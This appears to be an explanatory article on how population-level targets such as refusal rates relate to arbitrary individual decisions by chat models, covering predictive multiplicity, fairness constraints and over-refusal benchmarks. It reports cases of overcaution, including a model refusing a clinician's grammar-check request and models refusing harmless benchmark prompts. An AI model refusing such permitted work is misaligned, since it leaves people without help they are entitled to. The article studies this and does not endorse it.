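# Population-level behavioural targets and arbitrary individual responses in AI models

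## What are population-level targets, and when is a single response arbitrary?

A population-level target is a goal that a developer states as an average or rate over many requests, such as "refuse under 1% of harmless requests". Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tune and judge them by many such figures. But each question gets a single response, and a figure for the whole population may reveal very little about it. This matters most for borderline requests, where reasonable people, or equally good models, differ over whether to comply. Many different sets of individual decisions produce the same rate, so a model can meet its target and still answer or refuse a borderline request for no reason anyone could give.

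*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, with three judge models grading the responses against criteria that physicians had written. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.624 on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620, a statistical tie. GPT-5.5 refused none of the conversations, while Claude Opus 5 refused ten, each time returning an empty reply with a refusal code. In one of those ten, a clinician had pasted in a few sentences about a patient whose memory was getting worse, wondered whether to order an MRI scan or neuropsychological testing first, and added "grammar check and polish it".

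Correcting a doctor's grammar seems harmless, so this looks like over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. The refusals barely affected Claude Opus 5's average score, which would have been 0.631 without the ten refused conversations, well within the margin of error of its actual score. Anthropic had reported in July 2026 that the model had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and ten refusals in 610 conversations (1.6%) is consistent with that. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused three other conversations, all about Alzheimer's disease and related topics.

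### How a chat model comes to answer or refuse

Developers first pretrain a chat model's neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it doesn't consistently help with requests or decline them. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations that demonstrate good answers and refusals.

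Preference judgements come next. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, crowd workers do some of this selection, and the later stages of training aim for behaviour that fits a written document, Claude's constitution.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these judgements to train a reward model that scores responses numerically. The usual method fits the scores so that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chat model to earn a higher average reward over many prompts, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Direct preference optimisation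 (DPO) adjusts the chat model without a separate reward model, making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Both methods improve an average over a large batch of examples, and neither requires a particular response to any single borderline prompt.

Training involves several random choices, including the order of the training examples and the responses the model generates during RLHF. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a slightly different model.

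Chance enters again when the finished model responds. The model gives every possible next token a probability, the software draws one, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose a response depends on its first word, and at temperature 1 the model gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle the user always gets "Sure". Flathers and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0 where they could, but some providers fix the setting or reject attempts to change it.

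Finally, the model may not make the decision at all. Many products run classifiers, separate programs that check a request or response and can block it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers set by training) but differ in these safeguards, so one can block a request that the other lets through. With the earlier Fable 5, a flagged request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to an older model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, which is also a population rate. The clinician's refusal may have come from a filter of this kind, but an empty reply with a code attached isn't enough to tell whether the filter or the model refused.

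### Refusal rate, harmlessness win-rate and calibration score

The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of responses. Developers want it high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. Measuring it requires a rule for what counts as a refusal. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each at temperature 0.7, and a panel of judge models (normally three) labelled how far each response complied. They used the most common label, or the most restrictive one if all three judges disagreed, which can only raise the rate. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so the measure distinguishes between models. However, it doesn't show which requests were refused. For example, ten refusals in 610 conversations could be any of about 1.8 × 10^21 sets of ten.

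In September 2026, OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra model as a "Pareto improvement" over its predecessor in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. A Pareto improvement is a gain on at least one of these measures without a loss on the other. Because the claim is about totals, it can be true even if the new model refuses a particular harmless request that the old one answered.

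A win-rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. For a harmlessness win-rate, the judge picks the less harmful response. A new model that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons has a win-rate of 60%, and 50% means parity. Absolute scores vary with how strict the judge is, and comparisons avoid this problem. In the mental-health test, the judge Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 above the overall mean and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 below it, though they put the 20 models in nearly the same order. But a win-rate depends on the opponent and on the judge's taste, which reasonable people would dispute when a request is borderline.

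Calibration is a population-level target for a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A common score, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 70% confidence and gets 42 right, a gap of zero, then gives another 40 at 90% confidence and gets 32 right, a gap of 10 percentage points. Its error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, where 0 is perfect. The individual decision here is how much confidence the model attaches to one answer.

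### What "arbitrary" can mean

Here, a decision is arbitrary if it could equally have gone the other way and no stated reason supports it. People use the word in three situations, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The simplest kind of arbitrary response is one that varies when someone asks the same model the same thing again. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, the response's label (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. The seeds controlled only how responses were sampled, and the trained model stayed the same. Refusal can therefore be measured as how often a model refuses a given prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer,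 sampled 25 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as consistently refused only if at least 80% of them were scored as refusals.

A response can also be arbitrary even if the model gives it every time, because it may depend on chance in training. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) gives an example from a much simpler technology. Cooper trained 100 classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will commit another crime, varying only the random seed and the accompanying resampling of the data. All 100 made the same prediction for one person, but they split 50 to 50 on another. Any one of them would still give the second person the same prediction every time, so a court using only one would see no sign of the disagreement. Cooper measures this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree on a given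 case. Self-consistency can't be measured by querying one model repeatedly.

The alternative models must be ones that somebody might have released. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) restrict the comparison to "good models", those that pass the developer's own selection criteria. A botched training run's refusal of the clinician's note shows little, but if an equally good run would have polished the note, then what the clinician got was decided by the developer's choice of seed, the review's standard example of an arbitrary choice.

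A response that never varies under resampling or retraining can still be arbitrary if there is no reason behind it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach is entirely consistent, but the selection is arbitrary because sneaker colour has nothing to do with winning races. The chapter also treats inconsistency as a kind of arbitrariness, whether one official wavers or several officials are each consistent but disagree with one another. The first case resembles a model that changes its response on a second request, and the second resembles Cooper's 100 classifiers, except that the public only ever deals with one of those classifiers.

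A hypothetical model helps show the difference between an arbitrary response and a wrong one. It follows a fixed rule with no randomness, refusing every request with an odd number of words and answering the rest.

| Request | Words | Response | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I pick a lock?" | 6 | Answers | Open to dispute |
| "How do I pick my own lock?" | 7 | Refuses | Probably not |
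| "Help me break into my neighbour's house" | 7 | Refuses | Yes |
| "Help me break into my neighbour's house tonight" | 8 | Answers | No |

The third decision is correct, but it is as arbitrary as the fourth because the word count doesn't justify either. Lowering the temperature wouldn't make the decisions less arbitrary, since the model is already deterministic. Retraining wouldn't expose the quirk if every training run picked it up from the data. By contrast, if a developer has a written rule against giving anyone lock-picking instructions and its model turns away an apprentice locksmith, the refusal may well be a mistake, but it has a reason that the apprentice can read and dispute.

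Variation in responses doesn't prove that they are arbitrary. A developer might decide that two responses are equally acceptable and let the model give either one at random, as a school might fill its last places by lottery. Ganesh and colleagues reserve the word "randomness" for arbitrariness that someone deliberately controls.

The clinician's refusal is harder to classify. It recurred when Flathers and colleagues sent the request again, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Claude Opus 5 to see whether another training run would have produced a model that polished the note. There may be a reason at the level of policy. Anthropic has written that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's hacking abilities, and that its classifiers will therefore block some benign or borderline uses. This explains why a filter blocks some harmless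 requests, but not why it blocks a particular one and allows a similar one.

### What it would mean for a target to be the cause

The first question is how often a model's decision on a borderline request is arbitrary, either because it would have gone the other way on a second sample or after a second training run, or because it rests on nothing that counts as a reason. The second is how much of this arbitrariness the population-level target causes, and how much would exist without it.

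Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 harmless requests and refuses only the 300 about locks, a refusal rate of 3%. The developer wants a rate under 1%, so it trains the model further and stops when the rate reaches 0.9%. The model now answers 210 of the lock questions and refuses 90, and nothing relevant distinguishes the two groups. Training to meet the target caused this inconsistency. The old policy was too strict, but it treated similar requests the same way.

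Now suppose that two training runs with different seeds disagree on 50 borderline requests, and the developer has set no target for refusals. The developer then adopts the 1% limit, which both models already meet. The limit did not cause the disagreement and does not resolve it.

To separate these cases, researchers can train models with and without the target, using several seeds for each, and count the borderline requests on which the runs disagree. If the count is higher with the target, the target is a cause. This count would miss decisions that are consistent but baseless, like those from the odd-word rule, so they need a separate check of what the model responds to. Ganesh and colleagues warn that training multiple models is expensive, especially when the models are large, so the full comparison is mostly practical only for developers.

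## How much can models with the same score disagree about individual cases?

Suppose two models each refuse 100 of the same 1,000 requests. They agree on every request if they refuse the same 100, and disagree on 200 if they have no refusals in common. In general, they disagree on 200 − 2k requests, where k is the number that both refuse. A refusal rate of 10% is compatible with any k from 0 to 100.

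If the models' refusals were independent, the second model would refuse about 10 of the 100 requests that the first one refuses (k ≈ 10), and the models would disagree on about 180 requests. Independent models that each refuse a share r of requests disagree on a share 2r(1 − r), and the maximum possible share is 2r for rates up to 50%. These two figures are close at low rates, so models with unrelated refusals disagree nearly as much as possible. The maximum grows with the rate, and two models that each refuse half of a set of borderline requests could disagree on every one of them.

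Error rates limit disagreement in a similar way. When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so two models with error rate e disagree on at most a fraction 2e of cases. On a set of harmless requests, every refusal is an error, so the two limits are the same. A refusal rate over a mix of harmful and harmless requests constrains disagreement less, because it doesn't measure how many of the refusals are errors.

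In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) coined the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models with nearly the same overall score conflict on individual cases. They proved that if the best model has error rate e, another model with an error rate up to ε higher can disagree with it on at most 2e + ε of cases. They also gave an example with 100 cases, each with two features that are either 0 or 1. It uses linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Four different linear classifiers tie for the best score, 75 correct, and two of them can disagree on 50 cases, which is the most the limit allows.

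| Features | Cases | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 0, 1 | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 25 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 25 | No | Yes (wrong) | No | No | No |

Any two of these models disagree on 50 of the 100 cases, which is twice the error rate of 25%. Each case gets a wrong answer from exactly one of the four models, so the choice of model affects everybody.

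### Measuring disagreement across many models

Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least two models in a set of equally good models disagree. For n cases x₁ to xₙ, it is

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)]

where the maximum runs over all pairs of models g and h in the set, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two models differ on that case and 0 if they agree. This is the version in Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. Marx and colleagues compared every model with a single baseline instead.

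Ambiguity treats a lone dissenter and an even split alike. It can also only rise as researchers add models to the set, so an ambiguity figure means little without the number of models. Self-consistency, Cooper's measure of agreement between training runs, avoids both problems. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, estimated it by training B models and counting how many answer no (B₀) and how many answer yes (B₁):

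self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

With 101 models, estimated self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and 0.495, its minimum, when they split 50 to 51. A split of 18 to 83 gives about 0.7. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so a case that every model gets wrong has perfect self-consistency. One minus the average self-consistency over all cases is the average disagreement between two models.

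Models with the same score can disagree widely about individual cases. Long and colleagues proved that m models, each with error rate e and each equally accurate across demographic groups, can reach an ambiguity (the share of people on whom at least two models disagree) of 100% or m × e, whichever is smaller. In the proof, each model is wrong about different people.

For example, 20 models might each have a 5% error rate on the same 1,000 people, who are split into groups of 600 and 400. The first model misjudges 30 people in the larger group and 20 in the smaller, which is 5% of each. Each later model misjudges another 30 and 20 people, none of whom an earlier model misjudged. Every model is 95% accurate and has the same error rate in both groups, yet each person gets a wrong answer from one of the models, so ambiguity is 100%.

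However, two models from this set disagree about only 100 of the 1,000 people, and each person's self-consistency is 0.9. A person assigned one of the 20 models at random has a 95% chance of a correct decision. The proposition also allows any conceivable model, including ones that no real training run would produce. It proves that accuracy and equal treatment of groups can't rule out high ambiguity, but experiments are needed to find out how much models disagree in practice.

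### What happens when researchers retrain a classifier

Cooper and colleagues measured self-consistency for everyone in the test data, not just the two people in the earlier COMPAS example. They set aside part of the data for testing and drew 101 training sets from the rest by resampling, so some records appeared several times in a set and others not at all. They trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on each set. They repeated the procedure for ten different divisions of the data.

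On COMPAS, nearly a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their predictions were close to coin flips. About half were below 0.7. On Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, most people were above 0.9, although predictions were less consistent for men than for women. The COMPAS models had fairly similar error rates across racial groups, so someone checking only those rates would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

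Resampling mimics collecting somewhat different data, so these figures include more than the effect of the random seed. Models trained on identical data can also differ by chance. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) gives two conditions under which this happens, which are that training involves randomness and that the class of possible models isn't convex. In a convex class, blending two models always yields another model in the class. Neural networks of a fixed size generally lack this property, and different training runs can settle on different solutions.

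Marx and colleagues also studied COMPAS, but they deliberately searched for linear classifiers that disagreed. They found one that was only 1% less accurate than the best classifier but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. Across all the classifiers within that margin, the predictions for 44% of people depended on which one was used. These figures describe models a developer could have chosen, whereas Cooper and colleagues measured what a training process tends to produce.

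Of these experiments, the one by Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, is the most similar to a chat model's safety training. They took a language model that detects toxic text and fine-tuned it 40 times on the ToxiGen dataset, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the model's final decision layer and the order of the training data. They discarded the five models that were measurably worse than the published version and kept the other 35. They repeated the process with a second model and the Jigsaw dataset, keeping 16 of 20.

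Across four test datasets, the ToxiGen models had an ambiguity of 34.2% and the Jigsaw models 23.9%. This means that for roughly 30% of the sentences, at least one other seed would have reversed the decision about whether the sentence was toxic. With the Jigsaw models, ambiguity was more than twice as high for sentences about race as for sentences about women or men.

Gomez and colleagues compare each of these decisions to a judge flipping a coin, but that overstates how evenly the models typically split. On average, two ToxiGen models disagreed on only 8.3% of sentences. Among the 34.2% of sentences with any disagreement, that is equivalent to a split of about 14% to 86%. Some splits were surely closer to even, but many of these sentences must have had only a few of the 35 models differing from the rest.

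They also used two datasets that record each human annotator's judgement. The models disagreed more often on sentences that had divided the annotators, as one would expect if some sentences are hard to classify. But the models also disagreed on some sentences that every annotator had labelled the same way, so the uncertainty there came from the models.

### What happens when developers add a fairness target

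All these experiments measure disagreement among models with the same score, but they do not test whether pursuing that score causes the disagreement. Among the classifier studies, Long and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared models before and after imposing a group fairness target. Group fairness targets are population-level targets that require similar rates across demographic groups.

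One of their fairness measures, mean equalised odds, is the average of two gaps between groups. The first is the gap in how often the classifier predicts yes when yes is correct, and the second is the gap in how often it predicts yes when no is correct. If a classifier identifies 80% of the strong students in one group and 60% in another, and wrongly labels 30% and 20% of the weaker students as strong, the measure is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. Zero would mean that both rates were equal across the groups.

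Long and colleagues trained ten classifiers on the same data with different seeds, then applied several standard fairness methods to each. One dataset covered 50,000 students who took a Brazilian university entrance exam, and the classifiers predicted whether a student's mark was high or low. The fairness methods reduced the gap measure from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

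Each student received a score from 0 to 1, which varied across the seeds. Two of the methods, reduction and reject option classification, reduced that variation for about half of the students and greatly increased it for the other half. In another student-performance task, the original classifiers mostly agreed. With the fairness method, about half of the students still got consistent predictions, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

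An extra requirement can increase disagreement, even though it seems to leave fewer models to choose from. Long and colleagues give an example with a single feature x, where the classifier says yes to everyone above a threshold. Without a fairness target, only a threshold of 0 gives the lowest error rate. But the gap measure at 0 is 0.15, and the target allows at most 0.10, so 0 is ruled out. Two other thresholds then tie for the lowest error rate among those that remain. Anyone whose x lies between them gets a yes from one classifier and a no from the other, and neither accuracy nor fairness gives the developer a reason to prefer either classifier.

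A requirement can never add models to a fixed list. In the example, the set of models tied for best grew because the fairness target eliminated the single best model and the developer had to accept a slightly higher error rate. If the developer had insisted on the original error rate, the target could only have reduced the disagreement, in this case by leaving no acceptable model.

Two findings make it less clear that the target itself was responsible. Models under strict fairness targets varied about as much as models under lenient ones, whereas one might expect a stricter target to do more harm if the target were the cause. A fairness method called leveraging also reached good fairness and accuracy on the Brazilian data, and its models agreed on 90% of students, so the choice of method mattered a great deal.

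The third complication is that the experiment measures variation in scores rather than in decisions. If two classifiers score a student at 0.49 and 0.51, they make opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5. If a fairness method then pushes those scores to 0 and 1, the measured variation jumps but the decisions stay the same. Long and colleagues observed that scores clustered near 0 and 1 after the fairness methods were applied, so some of the measured increase may not reflect new conflicts between decisions. Their experiment is good evidence that common ways of meeting a fairness target can leave some people's outcomes less stable, but weaker evidence about how many decisions those methods changed.

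Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, studied whose predictions change when a developer corrects a biased model. For each of five datasets, they trained one neural network for accuracy alone. They then used several methods to produce fairer replacements, which they tuned to match each other closely in accuracy and fairness. For each replacement, they listed the people whose prediction had changed. They measured the overlap between the lists by dividing the number of people who appeared on all of them by the number who appeared on at least one.

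The overlap was below 9% on all five datasets, and below 2% on one credit dataset when the target was equal acceptance rates for two groups. The credit figure is weak evidence of disagreement because one method changed the predictions of only 0.42% of people there, while another changed 18.41%. The overlap could hardly have exceeded 2% even if the second method had changed the prediction of everyone affected by the first. On Adult, the income dataset, the methods changed more similar numbers of predictions, and the overlap could have been as high as 45%. The overlap of under 9% on Adult therefore reflects real disagreement about whose prediction to change.

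Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. These are the shares of people whose predictions changed under methods aiming at equal acceptance rates:

| Method | Adult, average run | Adult, all ten runs | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% | 4.15% | 16.54% | 1.51% |
| Reject option classification | 11.17% | 11.17% | 13.64% | 13.64% |
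| Learning fair representations | 11.66% | 2.40% | 24.51% | 3.25% |
| Threshold optimiser | 8.57% | 8.49% | 15.98% | 13.52% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.89% | 0.06% | 31.12% | 29.70% |

Reject option classification is perfectly stable here because it follows a fixed rule and Krco and colleagues always applied it to the same network. The rule changes the least certain decisions, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the privileged one. A deterministic correction like this can still depend on chance if the underlying model does. When Long and colleagues applied it to classifiers trained with ten different seeds, its results varied widely for some students.

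Exponentiated gradient reduction, which Long and colleagues call reduction, changed almost 19% of predictions on Adult in a typical run, but almost nobody's prediction changed in all ten runs. The method returns a random mixture of classifiers, which may partly explain this variation. More than 37% of its changes on Adult favoured the privileged group or went against the disadvantaged one, so they did nothing directly to equalise acceptance rates. Krco and colleagues suggest that some of these may have been side effects of keeping accuracy high. Applying the fairness target therefore changed the decisions these people received for reasons unrelated to fairness.

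### Why models usually disagree less than they could

Two models with the same error rate could disagree on up to twice that share of cases, but Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that image classifiers typically disagree at a rate close to their error rate. They trained pairs of neural networks on the same images with different starting weights or a different order of training examples. The disagreement rate was usually about 77% to 100% of the error rate, so a pair with 10% error would disagree on roughly 8% to 10% of images.

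If training runs are calibrated when taken together, two runs disagree, on average, as often as one run is wrong. In a group of yes-or-no cases where 70% of runs say yes to each, joint calibration means that yes is the right answer for 70% of the cases. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 0.42. The two probabilities are equal for any other percentage too, so they are equal on average over all cases. Runs can therefore be well calibrated together even when their answers to individual cases depend on the random seed.

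This equality fails if the runs are often unanimous and wrong, as seems to be the case for the toxicity models. The published ToxiGen model was only 58.1% accurate on DynaHate, a dataset of deliberately difficult sentences. If its 35 retrained versions did about as well, they had an error rate of around 42% and must have shared most of their mistakes, because two of them disagreed on only 8.4% of the sentences.

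Some shared mistakes are unavoidable. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) distinguishes errors due to noise in the data from errors due to uncertainty about which model is best. In the first type, all good models are wrong together, as when someone with every sign of low risk commits another crime. Equally good models tend to disagree on cases of the second type, which more data or a better model could resolve. In an illustration from the paper, two classifiers that are each 80% accurate disagree on 29% of cases. They would disagree on 32% if their errors were independent, and on 40% at most.

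*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that disagreement can be modest. It studies RisCanvi, a system Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether a person will return to prison for a new crime. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build a pool of 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups. They then tested the models on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019.

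Two models drawn at random from the pool agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement was about people whose scores were close to the threshold between the two predictions. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts about a person, so they weren't near-copies.

Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest average self-consistency that a pool of models can have for a given average error rate, e. The minimum occurs when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. In a large pool, the models can't all make errors on entirely separate cases, so the corresponding disagreement approaches 2e(1 − e), the same as for independent errors. The models that started their search were 64.6% accurate on the test data. For 78 models with that accuracy, the formula gives a minimum agreement of about 54%, far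 below the 91% that Singh and Castillo observed.

Singh and Castillo present their result as a contrast to earlier findings of severe multiplicity. Set beside the toxicity experiment, however, it looks much the same:

| Models | Number compared | Cases with any disagreement | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example with 5% error | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Gomez and colleagues, ToxiGen | 35 | 34.2% | 8.3% |
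| Gomez and colleagues, Jigsaw | 16 | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Singh and Castillo | 78 | about 30% | 9% |

Gomez and colleagues emphasised the 34.2%, while Singh and Castillo emphasised the 91% agreement. Both descriptions are accurate. People who want to know whether the choice of model could have changed their own outcome need a figure like the 34.2%. To estimate how many decisions will change when they switch models, developers need a figure like the 91%.

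By contrast, Cooper and colleagues found that about half of the people in their COMPAS test had a self-consistency below 0.7. Several features of Singh and Castillo's study could explain the difference. They kept the training data fixed, used simple linear models, and required that a worse record never lower a person's risk score. They suggest that this last requirement and the limit on group differences may have narrowed the pool of models. That is consistent with the threshold example, where the effect of a constraint depends on whether the developer also accepts a higher error rate. But their search found only a sample of the possible models, so an equally good model that it missed might have given a different prediction for some of the people on whom all 78 agreed.

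Better models can also reduce disagreement. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five types of medical image. They trained 50 for each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the starting weights of the final layer. The share of images on which the 50 models were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

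They then compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with a similar one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans, the larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of images with a unanimous prediction by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasounds, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the unanimous share by 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, where it was hardly more accurate, it was also hardly more consistent.

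The share of X-ray images classified unanimously differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the two networks, but 5.2% of images were unanimous under one network and disputed under the other. An aggregate measure of arbitrariness can therefore hide changes in individual cases, just as accuracy can.

Some of this disagreement may also be between models that aren't equally good. With one design, accuracy on breast ultrasounds varied by up to 16% between seeds, yet the differences weren't statistically significant. A small test set makes it hard to tell better models from worse ones, so researchers may treat them as equally good.

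### What carries over to chat models

The arithmetic of overlapping refusals also applies to chat models, since it requires only that each response count as a refusal or not. The limit based on error rates applies only to requests with a right answer, such as plainly harmless ones. For borderline requests, where reasonable people dispute which response would be the error, only the looser limit based on refusal rates applies. If two models each refuse about half of these requests, they could disagree on nearly all of them.

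An average over all requests can also hide how much models differ on borderline ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are borderline, and two models disagree on 100 of these and no others. They disagree on only 1% of all requests, but on 50% of the borderline ones. The recidivism and toxicity results both suggest that disagreement is concentrated in difficult cases, so a low overall rate for chat models would be weak evidence that they agree on those cases.

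Disagreement also depends on whether the models share a starting point. Cooper and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch, whereas a developer that repeats only the later stages of chat training starts each time from the same pretrained network. The toxicity and medical experiments are closer to the developer's situation, because their models shared a pretrained network and differed mainly in what came after. These models still disagreed on many individual cases, but far less than independent models would have.

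Even chat models from different companies often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they often chose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of such questions, although there is no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

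These figures don't translate directly into agreement about refusals, because models can share errors and still disagree often. On a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. In the Colombian test, the best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The best model was therefore wrong, and another right, on at least 7.9% of the questions.

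Chat models also vary in a way that these classifiers don't, because sampling can change the response to a repeated request. If researchers collect only one response from each of two training runs, they can't tell whether a difference comes from training or from sampling, so they need repeated responses from each run. Some responses comply only in part, so the measured disagreement also depends on how researchers separate answers from refusals.

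The fairness experiments are the hardest to apply to refusals. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score and refuses everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold never increases the refusal rate, so a cap on refusals permits every threshold above a certain point and none below it. If the error rate falls steadily to a single lowest point and then rises as the threshold increases, exactly one permitted threshold is best. The tie in the example by Long and colleagues can't arise here, because it depends on a gap between groups that can shrink when the threshold moves in either direction. A chat model has no such single threshold and many possible ways to reduce its refusals, so a cap might still leave it with several equally good policies, but experiments on refusals would be needed to find out.

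## What does a refusal rate say about which requests are refused?

Most evidence about which requests chat models refuse comes from over-refusal benchmarks, which are sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. Researchers choose these prompts because models tend to refuse them, so they are not a random sample of what people ask. The refusal rate on such a benchmark therefore depends on how researchers chose the prompts as well as on how the model behaves.

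### How researchers build over-refusal benchmarks

Röttger and colleagues released the first of these benchmarks, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, according to TAIRC's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*. One safe prompt asks for Harry Potter's criminal history, and an unsafe counterpart might ask for a real person's. Because XSTest has both kinds of prompt, a model can't do well by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. But XSTest soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama-3-70b, a 2024 model, could answer nearly all of the safe prompts properly.

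For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, such as privacy and violence. Mixtral then rewrote each one into five prompts that were meant to be harmless but still likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of these are harmful. They also collected 600 toxic prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

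Selecting prompts that models have refused raises the measured refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use, although even its prompts were made by rewriting toxic ones.

Two newer benchmarks use models to find difficult prompts. In one of them, *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote prompts that seemed harmful, another judged whether they were, and the writer used the judge's comments to try again. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. This produced 16,000 prompts, and human annotators screened the 1,100 used for testing.

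*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces OverBench, a benchmark of 450,000 prompts tailored to each of 25 models. For each model, the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate its refusals and identified the words that most influenced the classifier. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless prompts around those words. A hard subset contains 30,000 prompts that at least five models refused. Because OverBench has no harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

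The same models can look cautious or permissive depending on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested a fixed group of models on several benchmarks and found average refusal rates of 6.2% on OR-Bench, 12.1% on XSTest and 40.5% on FalseReject. The choice of prompts also affects some models more than others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025), Llama 2 models refused a relatively small share of prompts from a broad pool but a much larger share of a subset chosen to lie near the boundary between answering and refusing, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate changed less.

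A refusal rate also depends on how partial answers are scored. Zhang and colleagues sorted responses into direct refusal, full compliance and "safe partial compliance", where the model acknowledges a safety concern and helps while leaving out anything harmful. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 87.5% of the test prompts and at least partly with 99.7%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 12.5% if partial answers count as refusals and 0.3% if they don't.

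### What a correlation across models implies about one prompt

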